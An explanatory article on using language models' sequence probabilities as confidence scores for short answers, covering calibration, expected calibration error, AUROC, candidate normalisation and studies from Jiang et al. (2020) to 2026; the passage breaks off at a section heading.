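# Sequence likelihood as confidence for short free-form answers from language models

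## Answers, token probabilities and calibration

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, and chatbots use those probabilities to write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software can also report the probability of each token in an answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, called its sequence likelihood. Researchers have asked whether this number, or some adjusted form of it, can serve as a confidence, meaning a figure between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. One attraction is that the model already computes the probabilities while writing the answer, so using them takes no second model and no further questions.

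A short free-form answer is a word, phrase or sentence that the model writes in its own words. A fixed-choice question instead lists the possible answers, often under the letters A to D. Models can be good at judging how likely they are to be right when given lettered options, but this does not carry over to free-form answers, for reasons given in a later section.

### From tokens to the probability of an answer

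A language model writes in tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as starting from single characters and merging pairs into larger and larger tokens, following a list of merge rules. Byte-pair encoding began as a compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to language so that translation systems could build words they had never seen from smaller pieces, which systems with a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words could not do. Because models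 have different vocabularies, "Canberra" may be one token in one model and three in another.

At each position the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, on the basis of all the text so far. These scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

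Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are positive and add up to 1.

The chain rule of probability then combines these next-token probabilities into a probability for a complete answer. Write $x$ for the prompt (the question with any instructions around it) and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer $y$. The sequence probability is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\; p(\text{end} \mid x, y)$$

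Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give the same factorisation in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. It is exact and does not require tokens to be independent, since each token's probability is conditional on all the tokens before it.

The last factor in the product is the probability of the special end token, which the model chooses to finish an answer. Without this factor, the product is the prefix probability: the total probability of all strings that begin with these tokens. The end token also allows the probabilities of all complete strings to add up to 1, but it does not guarantee that they do. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a toy model over the letters a and b. While it is writing a's, it adds another a with probability 0.7, stops with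 probability 0.1 and writes a b with probability 0.2. After a b, it can never stop. Its finite strings therefore have a total probability of only one third, and the rest goes to strings that never end. The paper proves that this cannot happen with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so one can treat their complete answers to a question as a proper probability distribution.

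The examples throughout use an invented distribution over answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" For simplicity, each word counts as one token, as does the phrase ", Australia". The first token is "Canberra" with probability 0.60, "Sydney" with 0.25, "It" with 0.125 and something else with 0.025. After "Canberra", the model stops with probability 0.75 or adds ", Australia" with 0.25. After "It is", the model writes "Canberra" with probability 0.8 or "Sydney" with 0.2. Every other step has probability 1.

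| Complete answer | Steps that are not certain | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 × 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Canberra, Australia | 0.60 × 0.25 | 0.15 |
| It is Canberra | 0.125 × 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| It is Sydney | 0.125 × 0.2 | 0.025 |
| anything else | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The table alone does not determine how confident the model is that the capital is Canberra. Each score in the following sections gives a different confidence from the same six rows, and the differences are large.

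The simplest score is the probability of the answer. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) both write it as a product over the answer's tokens, with no separate factor for the end. The formula alone doesn't specify whether the end token counts as one of those tokens. For the one-word answer "Canberra", the probability is 0.45 with the end token and 0.60 without it.

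Vieira and colleagues point out that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. The tokeniser of GPT-2, an early open model, always encodes "the" as a single token, but the model could also produce it as "t" followed by "he". Strictly, the probability of a text is the sum over all its possible splits, but the usual practice is to score only the standard one. In the one string for which they compare splits, "Hello, world", the standard split is also the most probable, and they describe the share of probability on any non-standard split as typically small. For short answers, this error looks minor compared with those discussed below.

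### Picking one answer

The table shows a distribution, but a user sees a single answer, chosen by the decoding method. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at every step. In the example, it writes "Canberra" and then stops, which also gives the most probable complete string. Greedy decoding does not always find that string. If the 0.60 probability on "Canberra" were split evenly among four different endings, greedy decoding would still begin with "Canberra" and would produce a string with probability 0.15, even though "Sydney" has probability 0.25.

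*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, treats greedy decoding as an approximate search for the most probable string. But a better search does not always give better answers. The survey cites a 2019 finding by Stahlberg and Byrne that exact search in machine translation often returned the empty string. One explanation is that even the most probable string can have such a low probability that small estimation errors determine which string ranks first.

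Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. Over many runs, the bare answer "Canberra" would come up about 45 times in 100 and the bare "Sydney" about 25 times. There are infinitely many possible strings, so nobody can add up the probability of every string that meets some condition, but the share of samples that meet it is an unbiased estimate of that total. Re and colleagues give the variance of such estimates. For a condition with true probability 0.45 and $M$ samples, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 / M}$, which is about 0.05 with a hundred samples and 0.16 with ten, a common number that gives a rather coarse estimate.

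Many systems also divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. A sequence probability is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used to compute it.

### What the probabilities are probabilities of

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Its training minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Aboulalaâ notes that this loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its true frequency. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the expected loss, which is a reason to hope that the model's probabilities will be calibrated.

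A base model's token probabilities are trained to match the frequencies in text, and no term in the loss measures whether that text is true. In Aboulalaâ's phrase, high probability means "typical, not correct". If people who write about Australia often take Sydney for the capital, a perfectly trained base model will give "Sydney" a corresponding share of the probability. It will also split the probability of the right answer among the different ways people phrase it. Only experiments can show how much typical and correct answers differ on real questions.

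Most people use language models that have gone beyond the base model stage through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. Many of these models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes them toward replies that people rate highly. This reinforcement learning commonly includes a penalty, mentioned by Re and colleagues, for drifting too far from a reference model, but its main objective is to favour well-liked replies rather than to match the frequencies of text. This weakens the reason for hope given in the previous paragraphs. Citing earlier studies, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) state in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that calibration often degrades after this kind of training. Results for base models should therefore not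 be assumed to hold for chat models, or the reverse.

### Calibration

Suppose that some rule has turned the token probabilities of each answer into a single confidence. The confidence is calibrated if, of the answers that receive confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of calibration, in which 80 of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer with confidence 0.45 can't show that 0.45 was a bad number, whether the answer is right or wrong. The definition also assumes that correct answers can be distinguished from incorrect ones. For free-form answers, a grader (a rule, a program or another model) makes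 that judgment, and a later section discusses grader mistakes.

Confidences rarely repeat exactly, so in practice one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. For a calibrated score the points lie on the diagonal, and a point below the diagonal marks overconfidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

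$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $|B_m|$ the number of them, $n$ is the number of answers in all, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. Take 100 invented answers in three bins of equal width:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
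|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.12, so confidence and accuracy differ by 12 percentage points on average. Most of that comes from the top bin, where the model is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 90%. Such gaps can sometimes be narrowed easily by rescaling the scores afterwards (covered in the section on grading and metrics).

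If the same 100 answers are put into a single bin, their average confidence is 0.64 and their accuracy is 0.56, so the ECE falls to 0.08. It falls because underconfidence in the low-confidence answers cancels part of the overconfidence in the high-confidence ones. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, point out that a binned estimate can even be zero for a miscalibrated model. For example, if half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.7 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, and the gap between them is zero.

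The effect also appears in real evaluations. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of the confidences that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated in words on MMLU, a fixed-choice test. Moving from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. Stated confidences cluster on a few round figures such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moves many answers at once. Token probabilities are not rounded this way, so the instability may be milder for them. Lamb and colleagues prefer bins that hold equal numbers of answers, which avoid the separate problem of nearly empty bins.

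Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that no method can estimate calibration error reliably for every pattern of right and wrong answers. For a confidence that ranges around 0.5, the worst-case error in the squared version of ECE is at least 0.125, whatever the sample size. The difficulty arises when accuracy jumps up and down between nearly equal confidences. Chatterjee and Barber regard smoother patterns as the normal case, and there their own estimator, which compares answers with neighbouring confidences instead of using bins, comes close to the true value. An ECE of 0.05 therefore still indicates better calibration than one of 0.30, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods could come from the binning.

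### Ranking

A confidence can be useful without being calibrated. Someone who wants to check the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers by hand needs only a score that puts wrong answers below right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers score above it. The area under it has a simpler meaning, which Santilli and colleagues use as their definition (in terms of uncertainty, so with the inequality reversed):

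$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score of a random correct answer} > \text{score of a random wrong answer})$$

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in which the correct one scores higher, with ties counted as half. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

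AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because the confidence signals it studies were on scales that could not be reliably read as probabilities. Since AUROC does not depend on scale, a high value is no evidence of calibration. Lamb and colleagues show this with two answers, a wrong one at confidence 0.9 and a right one at 0.99. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.945 and only half of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0.445 with the three bins used above. Dividing both scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 1 but lowers the average confidence to about 0.09, which makes the scores grossly underconfident instead of grossly overconfident.

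Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same two answers each get a confidence of 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated because half of the answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

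## T5, BART and GPT-2: probability relative to a list of candidates

One way to turn sequence probabilities into a confidence is to compare an answer with its rivals. Given a list of possible answers, one computes the sequence probability of each and divides the probability of the chosen answer by the total for the list. With $C$ for the list, the candidate-normalised probability of an answer $y$ is

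$$q(y \mid x, C) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{c \in C} p(c \mid x)}$$

The scores of the candidates on a list add up to 1, so they look like a probability distribution over answers. Jiang and colleagues used this score to test the calibration of T5, BART and GPT-2, three text generators from 2019.

In the Canberra example, suppose the list contains "Canberra" and "Sydney", with sequence probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. "Canberra" then gets 0.45/0.70 = 0.64 and "Sydney" gets 0.36. The calculation excludes the other 0.30, which the model assigns to strings outside the list.

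### How the list changes the score

In the following table, the model's probability for "Canberra" stays at 0.45 and only the list of candidates changes. The rows with "Melbourne" use an assumed probability of 0.01 for that answer, taken from the 0.025 that the model gives to "anything else".

| List | Total probability | Score of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra; Sydney | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Canberra; Sydney; Melbourne | 0.71 | 0.63 |
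| Canberra; Melbourne | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Canberra | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Canberra; Sydney; "Canberra, Australia" | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Canberra; Canberra; Sydney | 1.15 | 0.39 |

Adding an implausible candidate barely changes the score, but omitting the one serious rival raises it from 0.64 to 0.98. Adding a second correct wording lowers it to 0.53, although the model is no less certain, and an accidental duplicate lowers it further. A candidate-normalised probability is therefore meaningful only relative to its list, and the choice of candidates partly determines how confident the model looks.

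Ding (2026) warns of the same effects in *JET*, which describes software for choosing among given answers, and adds that normalising a score does not by itself make it calibrated. In Ding's example, two candidates have likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02, which normalise to 0.75 and 0.25. Together the two answers hold only 8% of the model's probability, so the model would rarely write the first one despite its normalised score of 0.75.

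The same gap appears in real models. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) normalised probabilities over eight fixed answers, including "camel". In one comparison, Qwen2.5's average share for "camel" rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, while its rate of answering "camel" stayed at 1.8%.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) shows how much the choice matters for calibration. It computed ECE both ways for five small instruction-tuned models on five fixed-choice tests. One version used the raw probability of the chosen option label as the first token of the reply, and the other divided that probability by the total for all valid labels. Papers commonly report both versions under the same name. Over 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, the two ECEs differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in almost a quarter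 of the combinations. The difference was largest for Mistral-7B-Instruct on a sentiment test, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. Dividing by a total below 1 can only raise a confidence, so the raw scores there must have been far too low. The model usually chose the right label but put most of its first-token probability on tokens that were not valid labels.

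### How the 2020 study scored answers

Jiang and colleagues released their study in December 2020 and published it in a journal in 2021. T5 and BART each have one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, while GPT-2 is a conventional language model that continues a text. The main experiments used a T5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and a follow-up used the largest version, with 11 billion. BART had 0.4 billion, and GPT-2 large had 0.7 billion.

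The study also tested a version of T5 with extra training in answering questions. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) had trained T5 on eight question sets at once in *UnifiedQA*, after converting them all to plain-text input and output. The input for a fixed-choice question included its options, for example "(A) water (B) oxygen (C) protein (D) sugar", and the model had to write "sugar", not "D". Jiang and colleagues kept this format and gave BART and GPT-2 the same kind of training. They computed the sequence probability of each option's text and took the most probable option as the model's answer, rather than letting the model write one. They also normalised the probabilities over the options.

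The test questions were fixed-choice and came from two collections. The main one combined several sets on science, social situations, stories and reading comprehension, mostly with four options. The harder one was MMLU, on which even the largest GPT-3 had low to moderate accuracy at the time. Three of the sets in the main collection (RACE, MCTest and the science set ARC) had also supplied training questions for UnifiedQA. The test questions were separate from these, but the main collection was still closer to UnifiedQA's training data than MMLU was.

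A second kind of question came with a passage that contained the answer. Here every stretch of words, or span, in the passage is a possible answer. Scoring all of them would take too long, a problem that *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing* (2020) had already raised for tasks with very large sets of outputs. Jiang and colleagues built a short list for each question instead:

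1. They computed the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer and ruled out all tokens that did not occur in the passage.
2. They took the ten most probable first tokens and found where each occurred in the passage.
3. From each of these places they scored every continuation up to a maximum length, such as 20 tokens.
4. They kept the five most probable spans and normalised over those.

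This is closer to an open answer, since the model isn't given a list. But the answer must still be copied verbatim from the passage, and the five spans can include near-duplicates. For a question about civil disobedience, the list contained both "public official" (0.91) and "public officials" (0.01), as well as "head of government" (0.07) and "head of government of a country" (0.01). The scores also add up to 1 even when the right span is missing from the list, which can happen.

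### An ECE over all candidates

Jiang and colleagues computed ECE over every candidate on every list, including those the model did not choose. This is unusual, and it makes their ECE values look smaller than those of most later studies.

To see why, imagine a model that always gives one of four options a confidence of 1 and the others 0, and that is right in a share $a$ of cases. If only the chosen answers count, the ECE is $1-a$. If all the candidates count, a quarter of them have confidence 1 and a gap of $1-a$. The remaining three quarters have confidence 0, and a share $(1-a)/3$ of them is correct. The ECE is then

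$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-a) + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1-a}{3} = \tfrac{1-a}{2}$$

which is half as large. A model of this kind is as overconfident as its accuracy allows, so it makes a useful comparison for the reported figures. The fourth column below gives its ECE at each model's accuracy, treating all questions as having four options.

| Model | Accuracy, main test | ECE, main test | ECE if all-or-nothing | Accuracy, MMLU | ECE, MMLU |
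|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion | 0.313 | 0.231 | 0.34 | 0.268 | 0.248 |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.12 | 0.437 | 0.222 |
| T5, 11 billion | 0.359 | 0.206 | 0.32 | 0.274 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 0.816 | 0.067 | 0.09 | 0.479 | 0.175 |
| BART | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.35 | – | – |
| BART, after question training | 0.662 | 0.166 | 0.17 | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.36 | – | – |
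| GPT-2 large, after question training | 0.414 | 0.243 | 0.29 | – | – |

Without question training, all the models did little better than guessing, which would give an accuracy slightly above 0.25, so their poor calibration is not very informative. Among the trained models, UnifiedQA had an ECE of 0.095, not far below the 0.12 of an all-or-nothing model. For BART the two figures are nearly equal, at 0.166 and 0.17. Question training lowered the ECE of T5 and BART mainly by making them more accurate, and hardly taught them to spread their confidence when they were wrong. GPT-2 large gained 14 percentage points of accuracy, but its ECE did not change.

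Most of the scores were close to 0 or 1, which fits this reading. For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and the right answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00. Jiang and colleagues asked whether the models' probabilities were well calibrated and answered with "a relatively emphatic no".

Increasing UnifiedQA's size from 3 to 11 billion parameters lowered its ECE from 0.095 to 0.067 on the main test and from 0.222 to 0.175 on MMLU. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where Guo and colleagues had found that large modern networks were worse calibrated than small old ones. However, UnifiedQA's accuracy also rose with size, and that alone would have produced part of the improvement in calibration.

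On the questions with passages, T5 had an accuracy of 0.191 and an ECE of 0.166, and UnifiedQA had an accuracy of 0.401 and an ECE of 0.114. These ECEs are not comparable with the others, because a list of five spans contains more wrong candidates than a list of four options, and additional wrong candidates with low scores make the average gap smaller.

### Repairs

Jiang and colleagues then tried to fix the scores, first by further training. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer without regard to the other options. They replaced it with a loss that compares the candidates directly. If $s(c)$ is the logarithm of a candidate's sequence probability and $y$ is the right answer, the margin loss is

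$$L = \sum_{c \neq y} \max\bigl(0,\; \tau + s(c) - s(y)\bigr)$$

A wrong candidate adds to the loss only until its log-probability is at least $\tau$ below that of the right answer. Lowering it further doesn't reduce the loss, which may be why this loss led to less extreme scores. It reduced the ECE of the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA from 0.095 to 0.057 on the main test and from 0.222 to 0.144 on MMLU, with accuracy almost unchanged. An alternative loss, which directly maximises the candidate-normalised probability of the right answer, reduced ECE slightly less, to 0.065 and 0.161.

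The remaining fixes change the scores or the input, not the model. Temperature scaling here raises each candidate's sequence probability to the power $1/T$ before normalising, so a $T$ above 1 evens out the scores without changing their order. Another method uses decision trees to predict whether a candidate is correct from its score, the lengths of the question and answer, and some measures of uncertainty. Retrieval adds the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article to the question. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter model after training with the margin loss.

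| Repair | Accuracy, main test | ECE, main test | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss only | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.144 |
| + temperature | 0.769 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| + decision trees | 0.771 | 0.055 | 0.088 |
| + paraphrases | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.122 |
| + retrieval | 0.744 | 0.051 | 0.130 |
| + temperature, paraphrases and retrieval | 0.748 | 0.044 | 0.079 |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement, particularly on MMLU, where calibration was worst. The full combination lowers ECE on the main test from 0.095 to 0.044, but it also lowers accuracy by two points and is no better than temperature scaling alone on MMLU. With the 11-billion-parameter model, ECE on the main test was 0.034 with the margin loss and 0.032 with the full combination, a difference too small to mean much. BART and GPT-2 large had ECEs of 0.064 and 0.067 after the margin loss and temperature scaling.

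ECE over all candidates can be low even when the scores are uninformative. For example, giving each of four options a score of 0.25 on every question produces an ECE of zero. Flattening the scores can therefore improve this ECE without making them more useful. GPT-2 large reached an ECE of 0.067 with an accuracy of only 0.450, and the study did not measure how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. However, Jiang and colleagues chose the temperature using a loss that rewards high scores for right answers, which limited how much temperature scaling could flatten the scores.

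The best temperature also depended on the questions. Jiang and colleagues set it on their training collection and got 1.35. This was too high for the main test, where, together with the other repairs, it turned overconfidence into underconfidence. When they set the temperature on the test questions, they got 1.13, and the points of the reliability diagram lay almost exactly on the diagonal. In a list of two answers, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.983 at a temperature of 1.13 and 0.968 at 1.35, so the implied risk of error is nearly twice as high at 1.35. Finding the better temperature requires graded answers to questions like those the model will answer.

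The repairs helped least on questions with passages, the part of the study closest to free-form answers, where the ECE fell only from 0.114 to 0.103 at best. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the automatically built candidate lists are the cause. The entropy of the scores, which measures how evenly they spread over the candidates, was 0.40 for the extracted spans and 0.13 for the options of the main test. When the candidates are nearly identical, evenly spread scores may reflect uncertainty about the wording as much as about the answer.

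### "Devoted" and "dedicated"

The paraphrase repair is meant to account for an answer's probability being split among several wordings. Jiang and colleagues translated each candidate into German and back to obtain other wordings, kept the five most frequent, and added up their probabilities before normalising over the list.

Their example is a question about how to describe Addison, who has practised for months for a driving exam, with the options "excited", "careless" and "devoted". The correct answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, but "dedicated" had 0.94, "dedication" 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11. These figures sum to 1.48, so they cannot be the sequence probabilities of four different answers to the same prompt. Presumably each wording replaced "devoted" on the list in turn, which would make the figures candidate-normalised. Either way, replacing "devoted" with its near-synonym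 "dedicated" raised the apparent confidence from almost none to almost complete.

The average improvement was far smaller than this example suggests, from 0.057 to 0.051 on the main test. Adding paraphrases helped, but only slightly beyond about ten. The candidates that benefited tended to belong to shorter questions. The effect may be small partly because the prompt already lists the options, and a model that has learned to copy one of them is unlikely to put much probability on a synonym. Free-form questions have no such list to constrain the wording.

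### What the study leaves open about free-form answers

Although T5, BART and GPT-2 are text generators, all the study's results concern candidate answers that came from a list or a passage, so they are not evidence about answers the models generate. Jiang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they considered free-form question sets but left them out, because a paraphrase of the correct answer is also correct and they found it hard to judge the models' outputs.

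One such set was in the UnifiedQA collection. One of its questions is what a drink from Narcissus's spring causes the drinker to do, and the reference answer is "fall in love with themselves". The source text has "Grow dotingly enamored of themselves". A model that gave this phrase would be right, but its answer would share only one word with the reference. Khashabi and colleagues graded such answers by their overlap with the reference, which gives partial credit, but a calibration curve needs each answer marked right or wrong.

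The negative result is still some evidence about free-form answers. The main test favoured the trained models: the right answer was always on the list, the wording was fixed, and their training had included similar questions. They were still overconfident. If a model cannot distribute its confidence sensibly among four visible options, there is little reason to expect it to do so among all possible strings.

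But the size and even the direction of the error may differ for open answers. For a list of distinct strings, the candidate-normalised probability is never lower than the sequence probability, and it can be much higher. If answers like "Canberra" were right half of the time, its normalised score of 0.64 would be overconfident and its raw probability of 0.45 slightly underconfident. An ECE measured on lists therefore can't replace one measured on open answers. The repairs don't carry over either, because the temperature of 1.35 applies to probabilities normalised over short lists, and the margin loss requires known wrong answers.

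### Newer models on candidate lists

The models of 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. On MMLU, Ding's software, which also picks the option whose text has the highest sequence probability, reached 85% accuracy with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, compared with 48% for the largest UnifiedQA. The prompts differ, but not enough to explain the gap. At 85% accuracy, even a model that always put all its probability on one option would have an ECE of about 0.075 by the 2020 method, so better calibration on this test would now be weak evidence of better confidence. Ding reports no calibration results, but he found that changing only the software that ran the graphics card changed the scores enough to alter 12 to 16 of 570 choices.

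*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) is the most direct successor on calibration. It uses 7,731 facts, each with a list of possible answers. Most facts have about six or seven options, but some have 60. The paper turns each candidate into a complete statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", computes the statement's sequence probability and normalises over the list. Its error measure resembles ECE, but it uses bins with equal numbers of answers and counts only the answer that the model ranked first. It therefore comes out higher than the 2020 measure for the same behaviour.

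| Model | Accuracy | Error, normalised score | Error, lead over second place | Error, average over five phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 53.9% | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | 51.0% | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6% | 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.083 |

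The plain normalised score is still overconfident for most models. Larger models do better within each family, but newer ones do not always. Gemma 3 12B is less accurate and worse calibrated than the older Gemma 7B. Kissling and colleagues found that calibration error generally falls as accuracy rises, which concerns them because it suggests that the improvement comes from greater factual knowledge rather than better estimates of uncertainty.

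Two simple changes improved the confidence estimates. The first uses the gap between the top two normalised scores as the confidence, so a close rival lowers it. The second asks for the same fact in five phrasings and averages the winning answer's scores, counting zero for each phrasing in which another answer won. This averaging brought the error to 0.053 or below for four of the five models in the table. It resembles the paraphrase repair from 2020, but it varies the statement instead of the answer, and its gains are considerably larger. The averaged score also helped decide when to trust a model. With Gemma 7B, discarding answers that scored below 0.1 removed less than 30% of them and raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 percentage points.

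The length of the list itself had a large effect on calibration error. When Kissling and colleagues cut the lists to five options, GPT-2 large had an error of 0.33 at an accuracy of 49%. OPT 6.7B had similar accuracy on a different test with four options, and almost the same error (0.32). For small models, adding wrong options lowered confidence faster than accuracy and so reduced the error. The error of larger models levelled off at 15 to 20 options. Kissling and colleagues think their error values are unlikely to transfer to practical settings, which usually have no predefined options. Their largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the results also provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

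### Lists that the model writes itself

An open question comes with no list of candidates, but the model can generate one. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) applies this approach to BART and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned T5, after training both models on the question sets SQuAD and HotpotQA. For each question, they collected 100 probable answers with beam search, a method that extends many partial answers at once. They then normalised the probabilities of these answers and summed their squares. The sum is high when one string or a few strings hold most of the probability.

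Flores and colleagues compared this score with the average log-probability of the tokens in the top answer. They measured the rank correlation of each with the quality of that answer, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order throughout. On SQuAD, the new score raised the correlation for BART from 0.39 to 0.49 but made almost no difference for Flan-T5 (0.577 and 0.582). On HotpotQA, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.26 for BART and from 0.30 to 0.45 for Flan-T5. The other candidates therefore carry some information about whether a generated answer is good. Flores and colleagues call this correlation "calibration", but their results only show how well the scores rank answers.

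*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) came closer to a usable probability but normalised a different quantity, the probability that the model answers "yes, this is correct" when it is prompted about each candidate separately. These judgments can contradict each other. For example, a model with no information about an actor might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and 60% to 1990. The method therefore divides the confidence in the main answer by the total over all candidates. A second model detects which candidates mean the same, so that duplicates count only once and rewordings of the main answer do not count as competing answers. This removes the distortion seen in the last two rows of the Canberra list table.

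The complete method also averages in how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Its ECE was lower than that of the best competing method by an average of 0.077 on the trivia set TriviaQA and 0.092 on the harder SimpleQA. The combination matters because the two sources of confidence often disagree. For Qwen3-8B, the candidate with the highest sequence probability and the candidate the model rated most likely to be correct were the same for only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

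Wang and Stengel-Eskin divide by the total only if it exceeds 1, so that a list without plausible rivals does not inflate the confidence. Under the same rule, sequence probabilities would never be normalised, because the probabilities of different complete strings cannot add up to more than 1. With "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the candidates, "Canberra" would keep its raw probability of 0.45.

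## Raw sequence probability as confidence

Raw sequence probability needs no list of candidates. The product of the token probabilities, not divided by anything, is itself the confidence.

### The event behind the number

The product is the probability that the model, sampling from this prompt at temperature 1, writes exactly this string and then stops. For "Canberra" this probability is 0.45. Without the end token, the product is 0.60, which is the probability that the reply begins with "Canberra", whatever follows. In a real model, such replies would include "Canberra, although many people say Sydney" and even "Canberra is not the capital". A one-word answer has only two factors, so leaving out the end token matters more than it would for a long answer.

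Neither event is the same as the answer being right. The raw probability can understate confidence because the model splits an answer's probability among several wordings. In the example, all the replies that name Canberra have a total probability of 0.70. The raw probability can also be too high, because a model may put 0.9 on one wording of a common mistake. The two errors can partly cancel, and we can only tell which is larger by measuring.

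Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, list three reasons why the product may not even match how often a system gives an answer. First, most systems alter the token probabilities when sampling, for instance by lowering the temperature. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales each token probability, so the model produces "Canberra" first with probability 0.82 and then stops with probability 0.90. The bare answer therefore comes up in 74% of samples instead of 45%. Second, programs usually clean up a reply or extract the answer from it, so many strings lead to the same answer, and nobody can add up all their probabilities. Third, some probability may go to strings that never end, though Du and colleagues proved that this does not happen with transformers.

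### How the prompt moves the number

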